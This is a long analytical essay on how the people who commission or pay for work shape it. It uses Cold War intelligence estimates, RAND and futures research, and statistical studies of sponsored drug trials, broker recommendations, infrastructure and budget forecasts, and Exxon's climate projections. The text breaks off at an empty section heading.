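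The analysts held to it in the 1969 estimate but yielded on other points. Pulcini writes that Helms, to avoid an open clash, made them add compromise statements that took account of other views. They raised their projections of Soviet ICBMs and, for the first time, declined to judge the maximum size of the force. Four agencies dissented in footnotes. An aide to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained that the text was "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". Congress approved Safeguard that year. The SS-9 never carried MIRVs, which the Soviet Union first deployed on newer missiles in the mid-1970s.

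Pressure is one possible reason for the higher projections. Another is that the Soviet arsenal had grown unexpectedly fast in the 1960s. The 1967 estimate already projected far more ICBMs for the mid-1970s than the 1966 estimate had, and in June 1969 Nixon complained that four years of projections had significantly underestimated Soviet deployments. The earlier, lower figures had been convenient for Robert McNamara, Johnson's defense secretary, who relied on the estimates when he argued against new weapons. Pulcini gives no sign that McNamara asked for low figures.

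Analysts can slant an estimate away from what the client wants as well as towards it. Nixon suspected CIA analysts of slanting their work to suit their own politics, and in one case he was partly right. Warner describes how the agency's economists insisted until 1970 that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, despite mounting evidence. Some of them later told a CIA historian that they had been determined not to give the military an excuse to widen the war.

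Critics of the estimates concluded that outsiders should check them. A State Department official had proposed this in 1966, but a White House staffer dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 exercise that greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces. The president's board of intelligence advisers revived the proposal in the mid-1970s. President Gerald Ford resisted at first. Early in 1976, under attack from the right wing of his party, he publicly abandoned détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. In May he authorised a panel of well-known hardliners, Team B, to write a rival assessment.

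This was a selection effect of the kind Holman and Bruner found among heart specialists. Nobody had to tell Team B what to conclude, because its members already thought the official estimates were too mild. Rovner adds that the regular analysts could tell from these appointments which way the administration expected their estimates to move. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union might build 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had only 235 that year. Seeking a second opinion was a sensible response to the underestimates of the 1960s, but a panel drawn from one side of the argument was likely to find errors in only one direction.

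### Iraq in 2002

In the autumn of 2002, as President George W. Bush sought support for a war against Iraq, members of Congress asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before they voted on authorising the war. The intelligence agencies prepared one in haste, and in October they stated with confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion in 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles.

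Rovner observes that the estimates grew more ominous in the second half of 2002 with little new information to justify the change. He concludes that American and British leaders pressed their agencies for certainty. But he acknowledges it is also plausible that analysts reasoned from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, because they had little fresh evidence after United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the region at the time, accepts that the belief in Iraqi weapons was widely shared, but thinks that knowing what policymakers wanted discouraged analysts from examining other explanations for Saddam's behaviour. Betts had been sceptical of most charges of politicization, but this estimate made him reconsider, according to a review of his book in The American Interest (2007).

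Official inquiries did not settle whether policymakers had influenced the estimates of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. Three Democratic members objected that the report failed to explain how intense the pressure on the agencies had been. A presidential commission agreed in 2005 that nobody had forced a change, but described a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Pillar writes that the British government eventually acknowledged that it had improperly mixed policy and intelligence.

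The two sides disagree partly because they define pressure differently. Investigators can detect direct politicization by asking analysts whether anyone pressured them, but they will learn much less about analysts who already knew which answer policymakers would welcome.

### Who chose the questions

All these disputes were about what the estimates concluded. The archives hold less about agenda effects, because questions nobody asked seldom leave records, but they do contain one long argument over who should choose the topics.

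Andrew Marshall, a member of Kissinger's staff, wanted the users of estimates to have more say in them. In June 1972 a working group he belonged to suggested that the White House staff and the State and Defense departments make recommendations for the schedule of estimates. John Huizenga, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, objected that policymakers had "parochial self-interested reasons" for wanting a role, and the proposal lapsed by the end of the year. In 1973 a new director, William Colby, abolished Huizenga's office and replaced it with individual officers, whom he told to keep in close contact with the White House staff. Policymakers had fair reasons to complain, because they thought the estimates lacked depth and wanted more on Soviet intentions. But the reform also gave them more influence over which questions were studied, even though they had a stake in the results.

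A policymaker who asks for only one kind of information can get a misleading picture even if all of it is accurate. In September 1967 Rostow told the CIA to prepare a list of only positive developments in Vietnam. Helms sent it with a cover note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war. Rostow removed the note and gave the list to Johnson.

The Bush administration got a similar effect by repeatedly asking the agencies to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Pillar argues that however fairly analysts handled each request, the volume of material they produced suggested that there must be something to find, and policymakers easily forgot that their own interest had generated it. Meanwhile, they neglected other questions, including what would happen in Iraq after an invasion. Pillar wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that no policymaker in the administration had asked him for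 an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war.

Analysts also drop topics without being told to. Pherson and Pherson consider avoiding a subject because the client would dismiss the analysis a worse mistake than slanting a report. Pillar describes officers who stopped attempting assessments that policymakers would attack or ignore, and worked on ones that policymakers would receive better. Neither account estimates how many reports went unwritten.

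Some leaders do ask for bad news. McNamara pushed the CIA hard to judge whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, although his own department was running the campaign. The agency repeatedly told him that the bombing was not significantly limiting the enemy's operations in the South. Carver later thought these studies were the CIA's most important contribution to Johnson's decision to cut back the bombing in March 1968.

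### Dissenting footnotes

Recording the dissent in a footnote worked well in 1961. Readers could see that the higher figures came from the Air Force, and the main text stayed closer to the truth.

In 1967 the CIA did not write a dissenting footnote, although it had argued for a higher count all summer. Adams could not add one himself, because only agencies could formally dissent. Helms was already fighting the military over the effects of the bombing, and he wanted this quarrel finished. He later wrote that it "didn't mean a damn what particular figures we agreed to". The footnote is a safeguard only if an agency's chief is willing to use it, and the chief is usually the person most exposed to pressure.

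A dissent can also be correct and have no effect on policy. In the October 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes, which other agencies treated as important evidence, were meant for enriching uranium. Both were right, but Congress still authorised the war later that month.

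Footnotes are most useful to readers who have not yet made up their minds, but they can even help the person applying the pressure. Laird attacked the habit of consensus in 1969, saying it could deprive policymakers of alternative views. The principle is reasonable, but the alternative view in this case came from his own department. Rovner notes that when an estimate contains several opinions, policymakers can pick the one that supports them and still claim the authority of intelligence.

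### What declassified drafts can prove

Rovner looks first for documents showing that policymakers demanded a particular finding. These are rare, since officials have good reason not to put such demands in writing. Without such documents, he requires three other signs together: several people making the same accusation, a sudden departure from normal practice, and an estimate that hides doubts or inconvenient views. The Vietnam dispute easily meets his standard, because historians can follow the figure from one dated draft to the next and read what the generals were saying as it fell.

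That record happens to be unusually full because Westmoreland sued CBS for libel in the 1980s over a documentary about the dispute, and the trial released what Moïse calls a huge amount of information. Two of Westmoreland's former intelligence officers testified that politics lay behind his ceiling on enemy numbers, according to War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong*. Even so, a cable Helms sent to Carver just before Carver gave way was still classified when Rovner wrote. The National Security Archive's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* describes the wider intelligence record of the war as "barely beginning to come into focus". The absence of a written order in another case is therefore weak evidence that nobody gave one.

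Even a complete file could not show what the same analysts would have written for a different president. Pillar gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, when analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. An agency historian later called the decision an "analytic coin toss". The analysts reported an attack, as the Johnson administration hoped they would, and later research suggests they were wrong. Their drafts could show how they read the messages, but probably not whether the president's wishes determined their conclusion, because the analysts may not have known themselves.

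The cases are also weak evidence of how common politicization is, because historians study the disputes that became scandals. Pillar would be surprised if policymakers' preferences did not have some influence on most intelligence judgements. The American Interest's *its complicated* (2013) disagrees, calling estimates "always deficient but almost never politicized". A fair test would compare the accuracy of a large number of routine estimates, some on subjects where policymakers badly wanted a particular answer and some where they did not care.

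## Archives: contract research and the futures its clients paid for

The officials who wrote intelligence estimates worked for the government that read them. After the Second World War, the American military also began paying outsiders to think about the future. These contractors left a different kind of record, made up of contracts, commissioned reports and recollections by people who were mostly proud of their work.

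The best-known contract research organization is RAND (short for "research and development"). The Army Air Forces set it up in October 1945 as Project RAND, to keep civilian scientists who might otherwise have left. It became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948, but the Air Force remained its main client for many years.

### What the Air Force bought

Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, quote RAND's original mandate as covering "the broad subject of intercontinental warfare, other than surface". The last three words excluded armies and navies, so the contract narrowed RAND's agenda from the start. Within that limit, RAND had unusual freedom. According to RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), the founders agreed that RAND should choose its own subjects as far as possible, and that its analysts would have access to decision-makers without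 having to defend the service's doctrine.

The Air Force still made requests of its own. RAND's first report, in 1946, examined whether a satellite could orbit the earth. General Curtis LeMay wanted it within three weeks because he knew the Navy had commissioned similar work, and it arrived two days before the Navy's. Rivalry between the services set the timing of the study, but the work was good, and it came about a dozen years before the first satellites.

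Some of RAND's later answers annoyed its clients. In the late 1950s, when planners thought only about all-out war, a RAND team used an imagined crisis in Iran to study how a limited nuclear war might be fought. The Air Staff delayed the release of the results but eventually allowed it. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, recalled that researchers with radical ideas first had to get past sceptical colleagues and "a nervous management". Ideas that failed at that stage never reached the Air Force, so its archives would contain no record that anyone had held them back.

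### The bomber bases

RAND's most famous study began in 1951 with a narrow question from its client, the Air Force, about how Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, should choose its overseas bases. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician. Wohlstetter at first thought it was a routine logistics problem, but he changed his mind after working on it for a weekend.

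Most of the bombers were B-47s, which could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return. Targets in the Soviet Union were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from bases in the United States, but as little as 200 miles from the closest overseas bases. The Air Force therefore planned to move the B-47s to a network of about 70 overseas bases when war began. Congress had already appropriated $3.5 billion for 1952 alone for bases at home and abroad.

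Wohlstetter's team noticed that bases close to the Soviet Union were also easy for Soviet bombers to reach. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared base systems by their distance from the targets, the best entry points through Soviet defences, the sources of supply, and the enemy's airfields. They expected that, under the existing plan, an attack would damage most of the force on the ground. Keeping the bombers in America and refuelling them in the air would be safer, but it would cost so much that the Air Force could afford far less striking power. The best system kept the bombers at home and used overseas bases only for brief refuelling stops.

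Many people in the Air Force and the Defense Department resisted, and the team spent months giving briefings. Wohlstetter later described a technique that suits a reluctant client. Where the facts were uncertain, the analyst should choose assumptions that favoured the existing plan, so that if the plan still lost badly, its defenders could not blame the assumptions.

The Air Force did change course, but accounts differ about when and why. Robert Zarate, who admired Wohlstetter, dates its acceptance of the main conclusion to late 1953. Henry Rowen, a member of the team, dates its acceptance of the advice on overseas bases to the end of 1955. The 1954 report calls the old plan the "formerly programmed" system, and Zarate takes this as a sign that the briefings had worked. But the report attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons. An exchange in The New York Review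 of Books concerned a harsher charge, that Strategic Air Command learned nothing new from the study. That is hard to believe given the months of resistance, though the Air Force may well have moved in the same direction more slowly without RAND.

RAND's study of bomber bases is an exception to the rule that clients get what they want to hear. RAND was free to widen the question, and the Air Force kept paying despite its irritation. The Air Force also had a strong interest in the answer, because a force destroyed on the ground was useless to it. Wohlstetter and colleagues noted that most of the planned overseas sites could serve as refuelling stops. They also noted that their study was about the choice of bases, not of bombers, and they did not ask whether the country should rely on bombers at all.

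Clients were less receptive to studies that threatened their identity. In the 1970s RAND researchers proposed pilotless aircraft, and the pilots who ran the Air Force did not welcome the idea. Builder thought it was at least 20 years ahead of its time, so the state of the technology may have been as much of an obstacle as the pilots.

### The Delphi method

RAND also developed Delphi, a method of forecasting by questioning experts, named after the Greek oracle. In an early published application, experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount.

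Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, applied the method to civilian life as well, looking up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. The experts never met. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and the science panel shows how the rounds worked:

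1. The experts listed inventions that they thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The researchers combined the answers into 49 items.
2. Each expert estimated how likely each item was to arrive in various periods. From these figures the researchers worked out the year by which each expert thought the item had an even chance of existing. For reliable weather forecasts the median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.
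3. The researchers announced that the panel broadly agreed on ten items, including weather forecasts, and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 for further study, reported how far opinion was divided, and asked anyone whose date was unusually early or late to explain why.
4. They sent round the majority view and the dissenters' reasons on the items that were still disputed, and asked for new estimates.

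Anonymity was meant to stop experts from deferring to a persuasive speaker, following the majority, or defending an opinion because they had already stated it in public. Anonymity also makes it harder for a panellist to please a superior. Opinions converged on the questions that the researchers repeated, where the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width.

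Forecasts can converge without being accurate, however, and the people running the exercise had a good deal of influence over the convergence. They decided which 22 of the disputed items to drop and reworded questions between rounds. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as the wording changed and the panel saw its own answers. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much the new wording had contributed. The automation panel ended with a median of 1990 for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, after a similar rewording had narrowed its disagreements.

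Gordon and Helmer chose the six subjects themselves and called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". They published the study as a staff paper, which did not represent the views of RAND or its sponsors. Even so, two of the six subjects were war and weapons, and 42 of the 82 people who answered were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer also searched the other panels' forecasts for military uses. Next to cheap oral contraceptives, they noted that these could be secretly added to an enemy's water supply. No panel dealt with environmental damage, although Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had appeared in 1962. Gordon and Helmer regretted having no panel on international relations.

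RAND's dependence on military money may explain this emphasis, but so may the timing. The first questionnaires went out in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when many people without military funding were also thinking about nuclear war.

The Air Force did pay for research on the Delphi method itself. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported experiments on group judgement that RAND had carried out under its Air Force contract. By then Delphi had spread far beyond the military. A later critique from RAND refers to hundreds of published Delphi studies with corporate, government and academic sponsors. Expert panels remain a common way to forecast AI.

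### New clients

In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) saw a new interest in the distant future among public and private planners, and in 1968 he helped found the Institute for the Future, which still sells forecasts. Herman Kahn, known for his calculations about surviving nuclear war, had left RAND before Helmer did and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. The federal Office of Civil Defense paid Hudson to study how Americans could be protected from a nuclear attack and recover afterwards. Someone else would have had to fund a study of whether the money would have done more good if spent on arms control. Hudson later sold companies a shared study of the business conditions they could expect between 1975 and 1985. A shared study suits questions common to all its subscribers, but it is a poor way to investigate harms they might be causing.

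In France, the Ford Foundation supported Futuribles, a project begun around 1960 by the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel, who was also one of Gordon and Helmer's overseas respondents. Futuribles commissioned essays from scholars on how political institutions might develop. *Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) describes the foundation as a key supporter of futures research in the 1950s and connects that research to an American ambition to influence European planning. De Jouvenel had been writing about political power since the 1940s, so this looks like a selection effect, in which Ford funded a scholar already working on the subject. The essays recorded what scholars expected and did not address what kind of future the public wanted.

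The Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, paid for the research behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, scientists and officials, wanted a study of the world's long-term problems and first considered a wide-ranging proposal by the systems analyst Hasan Ozbekhan. According to histories of the Club, the foundation found his method too vague. The Club turned instead to Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who offered a computer model, and the foundation funded a team there led by Dennis Meadows. The team modelled population, food, industrial output, pollution and natural resources, and concluded that growth would reach its limits within a century if existing trends continued.

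The Limits to Growth warned that growth could not continue indefinitely. Its funder, the Volkswagen Foundation, was independent of the carmaker. The foundation influenced the study's method, which in turn affected the question it addressed. The study's model treated the world as a single unit, so it could not show how hardship would be divided between rich and poor countries. A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built a different model to ask whether the world could meet everybody's basic needs, and found that the main obstacles were political. Canada's International Development Research Centre, which supports research in poorer countries, paid for that work.

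Forecasting later became an ordinary consulting business. The historian Jenny Andersson, writing in economic sociology (2019), describes a booming market for paid advice in the 1980s and 1990s. Its clients now include the United Nations, the European Union, the World Economic Forum and the world's largest companies. She argues that they buy a shared picture of the future rather than accuracy. Such a picture helps people coordinate, and it may come true if enough of them act on it. She therefore thinks it reasonable to see forecasts as "projections of socioeconomic interests". She also thinks forecasts let societies postpone problems they would rather not face, and she asks who holds futurists accountable for their predictions.

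Andersson's interviews produced examples such as a Texas oil-drilling consultant who did futures work on global warming, but they do not show that a particular client changed a particular forecast. Her history also suggests that clients' interests do not fully explain the forecasts. She writes that RAND's forecasters gave priority to their own tastes about what the world after the Cold War should look like. In *The Future of the World*, she counts peace activists and journalists among the early futurists, along with Cold War strategists. These groups differed in what they wanted from the future at least as much as in who paid them.

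### The navy's ocean and Britain's robots

Two cases from outside professional forecasting show more clearly how money can affect a whole field. *Science on a Mission* (2021), by the historian Naomi Oreskes, examines American oceanography during the Cold War, when the Navy was its dominant funder. Submarines hide in the deep ocean and find one another by sound, which bends as temperature and pressure change. The Navy therefore paid generously for work on underwater sound, deep currents and the shape of the sea floor, and knowledge of all three advanced enormously.

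Oreskes argues that the same money led oceanographers to think of the sea as a medium for sound and submarines, and to neglect it as a place where things live. In the 1990s scientists proposed to measure global warming by sending loud sounds across whole oceans. They met fierce public opposition because nobody could say with confidence what the noise would do to whales. The Navy also classified maps of the sea floor that would have helped geologists working out how continents move.

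Without the Navy, civilian oceanography would have had far fewer ships and might also have learned less about marine life. But what was and wasn't known closely follows the Navy's needs, and Oreskes supports this with letters and proposals in which scientists adapted their plans to suit the sponsor. That is better evidence of an agenda effect than any of the forecasting institutes provides.

In Britain, a funder's review led to cuts in AI research instead of redirecting it. The Science Research Council, which paid for most academic work in the field, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess it. His 1973 report approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but was scathing about the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect the two. Lighthill thought researchers had promised far too much and had underestimated how quickly the number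 of possibilities grows when a program moves beyond toy problems. Support then shrank at most British universities. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, with the Alvey programme, after Japan announced an ambitious computing project.

The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), shows that the council steered Lighthill's seemingly independent report, which is often blamed for the whole decline, from early on. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so his verdict was partly predictable. The council had doubts and picked a reviewer likely to share them, much as President Ford's administration did with Team B. Lighthill's technical criticism was still fair for its time, and a friendlier reviewer would have had to deal with the same disappointing robots.

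### A client with two parties

One way to protect a forecaster from its client's influence is to give it clients who disagree. In 1972 the United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on the consequences of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, oversaw its work. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, set up at about the same time, answered only to the defense secretary. Most of the OTA's studies began with a request from a congressional committee. Its reports normally set out options and the arguments for each, without recommending any.

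This arrangement made it hard for either party to dictate a conclusion, but the questions still depended largely on what committees wanted to know. The arrangement also left the office with few committed defenders. After Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections, Congress ended the office's funding of roughly $20 million a year, and the office closed in September 1995.

Some supporters saw the vote as punishment for unwelcome findings, since the office had angered Republicans in the 1980s by doubting that President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence would work. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated work available elsewhere. The new majority had also promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was an easy place to start. All three explanations fit the timing, and the vote alone doesn't show which mattered most. Many members of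 Congress placed some value on balanced advice, but no powerful group valued it enough to protect the office, and under-demanded research questions face the same problem.

### Following the money, and its limits

Histories of institutions are good at showing the order of events, for example that LeMay's request came before the satellite study, or that the Club of Rome changed its method before it received its grant. Where letters survive, as in oceanography, histories can also show that researchers adjusted a plan to please a sponsor.

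Like the declassified estimates, these archives can't show what the same people would have written for a different client. A successful institute's records also cover only the studies it completed, and the people who write about those studies are often its friends. RAND, for example, published its own anniversary essays, for which Builder chose one bold idea from each decade.

Funding also coincides with other influences on what researchers study. Andersson and Rindzevičiūtė (2012), in *The political life of prediction*, find that the security concerns of the two blocs dominated forecasting in the early 1960s. The Cold War created the military budgets that paid for the work, but it also gave researchers their own reasons to worry about war.

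In 1972 the Dutch and Swedish governments each created an institution to study the long term, drawing on methods that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was promoting across western Europe. Andersson and Keizer found that one relied on experts to foretell the future, while the other used prediction to offer the country several futures to argue about. Knowing who paid for each institution would not have been enough to predict this difference, which they trace to national debates over how far experts should guide a democracy.

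## Statistical comparisons of sponsored and independent work in other fields

Statisticians can roughly supply the comparison that archives lack by setting many sponsored studies or forecasts beside similar work by people without the same stake. Medicine has by far the most evidence of this kind. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s. Most trial reports name their funder, and trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to pool.

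### Drug trials

Cochrane's review combined 75 papers, and 25 of them supplied its ratio of 1.27 for favourable efficacy results. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company studies would. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop, gives the ratio as "about 30 times", apparently a slip for 30 percent.)

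Company studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results 17% less often. Some of the bias enters when authors interpret their results. The review found only four papers on harms, the closest parallel to research on AI risk. Company studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether sponsors play down side effects. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

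Company studies were as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at blinding (hiding who is getting which treatment), so poor technique does not explain the gap. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own products, or with a different dose of the same drug. None of these trials could have shown that a rival's drug was better. This choice of what to compare is an agenda effect, but it looks like a findings effect in a statistical comparison.

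A sponsor can also leave results out. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, told the National Academies workshop about internal company documents on gabapentin, a drug tested for nerve pain. A group of trials that showed no significant benefit went unpublished, and in some published trials the company had replaced the outcome it planned to measure with one that had a significant result.

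The gap was much larger in a study of review articles on secondhand smoke, which Bero also described. Reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were "almost 90 times more likely" than others to conclude that it was harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood. In the original study, 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco ties reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of the rest, a ratio of about seven. The year of publication, the topic and peer review made no difference. Someone writing a review decides which studies to include and how much weight to give them, which leaves more room for bias than a trial with a fixed outcome. Most reports on AI risk involve the same kind of judgement.

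### Which topics get studied

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney published the main review of agenda effects in 2018. They searched up to September 2017 for studies from any field on how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, and excluded studies concerned only with methods or results. They found 36 studies, which used three kinds of evidence.

Nineteen studies that counted research topics by sponsor showed that companies tend to favour questions about products, processes or activities that can be sold. Medical companies paid for research on drugs and devices. Food companies paid for more research on single nutrients, which they can add to products, than on overall diets.

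Seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These companies set out to build research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits, then spread those agendas through conferences and committees that included people from outside the industry. The other ten studies surveyed or interviewed researchers. Industry money was associated with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should have a role in setting agendas, and those who accepted industry money tended to be more comfortable with it.

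Fabbri and colleagues give no overall figure comparable to Cochrane's 1.27. Trials can be compared by whether they favour the product, but there is no standard list of topics that researchers ought to have studied. Of the food-industry projects in the count that found so much work on physical activity, only about 10% concerned highly processed food. Judging whether that share is low requires knowing what other funders were paying for at the time, and the count covered only industry projects.

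The Center for Indoor Air Research, funded by five tobacco companies, allows a better comparison because it ran projects both with and without peer review. Most were peer-reviewed and covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. None of these focused on secondhand smoke. The center funded its studies of secondhand smoke without peer review, and the industry used them in court. The companies were willing to pay for research on secondhand smoke, so cost or lack of interest can't explain its absence from the peer-reviewed projects.

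Comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored topics can also understate how much funders influence the research agenda. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* criticises earlier work for looking only at direct links with companies. If a company's conferences and textbooks influence what everyone in a field works on, the unsponsored group shifts too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The literature also has a narrow base. Bero, who campaigns for stricter controls on industry funding, helped write both the Cochrane review and Fabbri's. This doesn't justify rejecting the numbers, but more replication by people with other views would help.

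### Brokers and their clients

Forecasts are easier to judge than topics because they eventually turn out right or wrong. But honest forecasters also make mistakes, so a study has to find errors that an incentive would produce but ignorance would not.

Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* examined 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 or 1991. An investment bank manages such a sale for a large fee and also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Those analysts might know the company unusually well, which should make their advice better than other people's, but they might also want to keep a client happy. An internal Morgan Stanley memo described a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

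Analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on these companies in their first year of trading. Of these, 112 came from the bank that had managed the company's share sale and 102 came from other brokers. The table shows average returns minus the return on companies of similar size.

| Period | Recommended by the company's own bank | Recommended by another broker |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
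| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Banks tended to recommend their clients' shares after the price had fallen, when a client would most want help. Investors reacted less to these recommendations than to others, but still enough to lose money. After adjusting for company size, industry and timing, Michaely and Womack still found a gap of 15.5 percentage points over the year.

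Their best test compares each broker's recommendations on its clients with its recommendations on other companies, so a gap can't be explained by the broker's analysts being bad at their jobs in general. At 12 of the 14 large brokers, recommendations did better on companies that were not clients. If being a client made no difference and each broker's result were a coin toss, 12 or more of the 14 would show this pattern less than 1% of the time.

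This rules out a general lack of skill, but not sincere optimism. A company choosing a bank may prefer the one that values it most highly, and that bank's analysts may simply keep the view they held before it was hired. This would be a selection effect, with the client as the funder. Michaely and Womack could not use share prices to distinguish this explanation from a conflict of interest, so they asked 31 finance professionals which was more convincing. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they reflected badly on their own industry, but a poll of 26 people can't show what the analysts were thinking.

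Later studies disagree about how much harm the conflict did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, covered all investment-banking services and both existing and potential clients. They too found more favourable recommendations where more banking business was at stake, but concluded that investors properly discounted those recommendations. *Conflict or Credibility* even argues that the conflicts helped markets, because a favourable report could convey good inside news that securities law discouraged people from stating openly. The poor returns on clients' shares in 1990 and 1991 are hard to reconcile with that argument.

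### Rail passengers and budget deficits

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl 2013, first published in 2005) compared forecast with actual traffic in the opening year of 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions, and actual traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast. Rail forecasts were nearly always too high. They overestimated passenger numbers by an average of 106% when two unusual German projects were excluded, and by 65% when they were included.

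Honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions, as it did for roads. Forecasters should also learn from experience, but rail forecasts were no more accurate at the end of the 30-year period than at the start. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that rail projects usually compete harder for public money, which gives their promoters more reason to exaggerate. They also collected managers' and researchers' explanations for the errors in 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail, but not a main one for roads. They admit that the stated causes may not be the real ones.

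Errors in one direction are not enough to prove an incentive, because forecasts can be consistently too low without anyone wanting low figures. In one case from the study, Danish road forecasters adjusted their models to the fall in traffic during the oil crises of the 1970s, then kept underestimating traffic when it recovered in the 1980s. Their average error grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade.

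The sample also includes only projects that were built. Suppose planners make honest errors in forecasting passengers for ten proposed railways, some too high and some too low, and the government builds the three with the highest forecasts. Those three will probably carry fewer passengers than forecast, even though nobody slanted the numbers. Stiff competition for money would make this selection effect stronger for rail than for roads. The effect may explain part of the gap, but probably not forecasts that were double the true figure across decades and continents.

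Governments forecast their own budgets every year whether or not they build anything, so these forecasts largely avoid that problem. *Over-Optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examines official forecasts in 33 countries. De Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* charts Frankel's data, which show that forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic on average by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The optimism therefore grew with the time before a forecast could be checked. Any forecaster makes larger errors at longer range, but the errors in unbiased forecasts should still average out near zero.

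The euro's rules provide a sharper test, because member states had promised to keep deficits below 3% of national income. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up, found that most euro governments kept forecasting deficits below the limit even while they were running larger ones. Private forecasters looking at the same economies, who were not bound by the rule, did not show this pattern. The rule was supposed to impose discipline, but it gave governments a reason to forecast deficits below 3%.

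Since 2000, independent panels of experts in Chile, rather than the government, have estimated the key long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit counts as temporary. Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts have not been overly optimistic since then, even in booms. This is only one country, and its governments may have been unusually careful anyway, but it is encouraging that the bias disappeared when independent experts took over the estimates.

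### ExxonMobil's private forecasts and public doubts

In the cases above, the incentive distorted the forecast. At Exxon it seems to have affected what the company told the public, while its scientists' forecasts stayed accurate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every available projection of global temperature that company scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. Meanwhile, the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

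This is roughly what the worked example predicted for a company that gains from knowing about a hazard and loses when the public knows too. But not all of the forecasts were secret. Company scientists published some in journals, and some reproduced outside researchers' models. Although the study covers only one company and the documents that survive, it shows that a test can find no bias in a company's forecasts while the public is being misled, if the test uses forecasts that the public never saw.

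### Two payers with opposing interests

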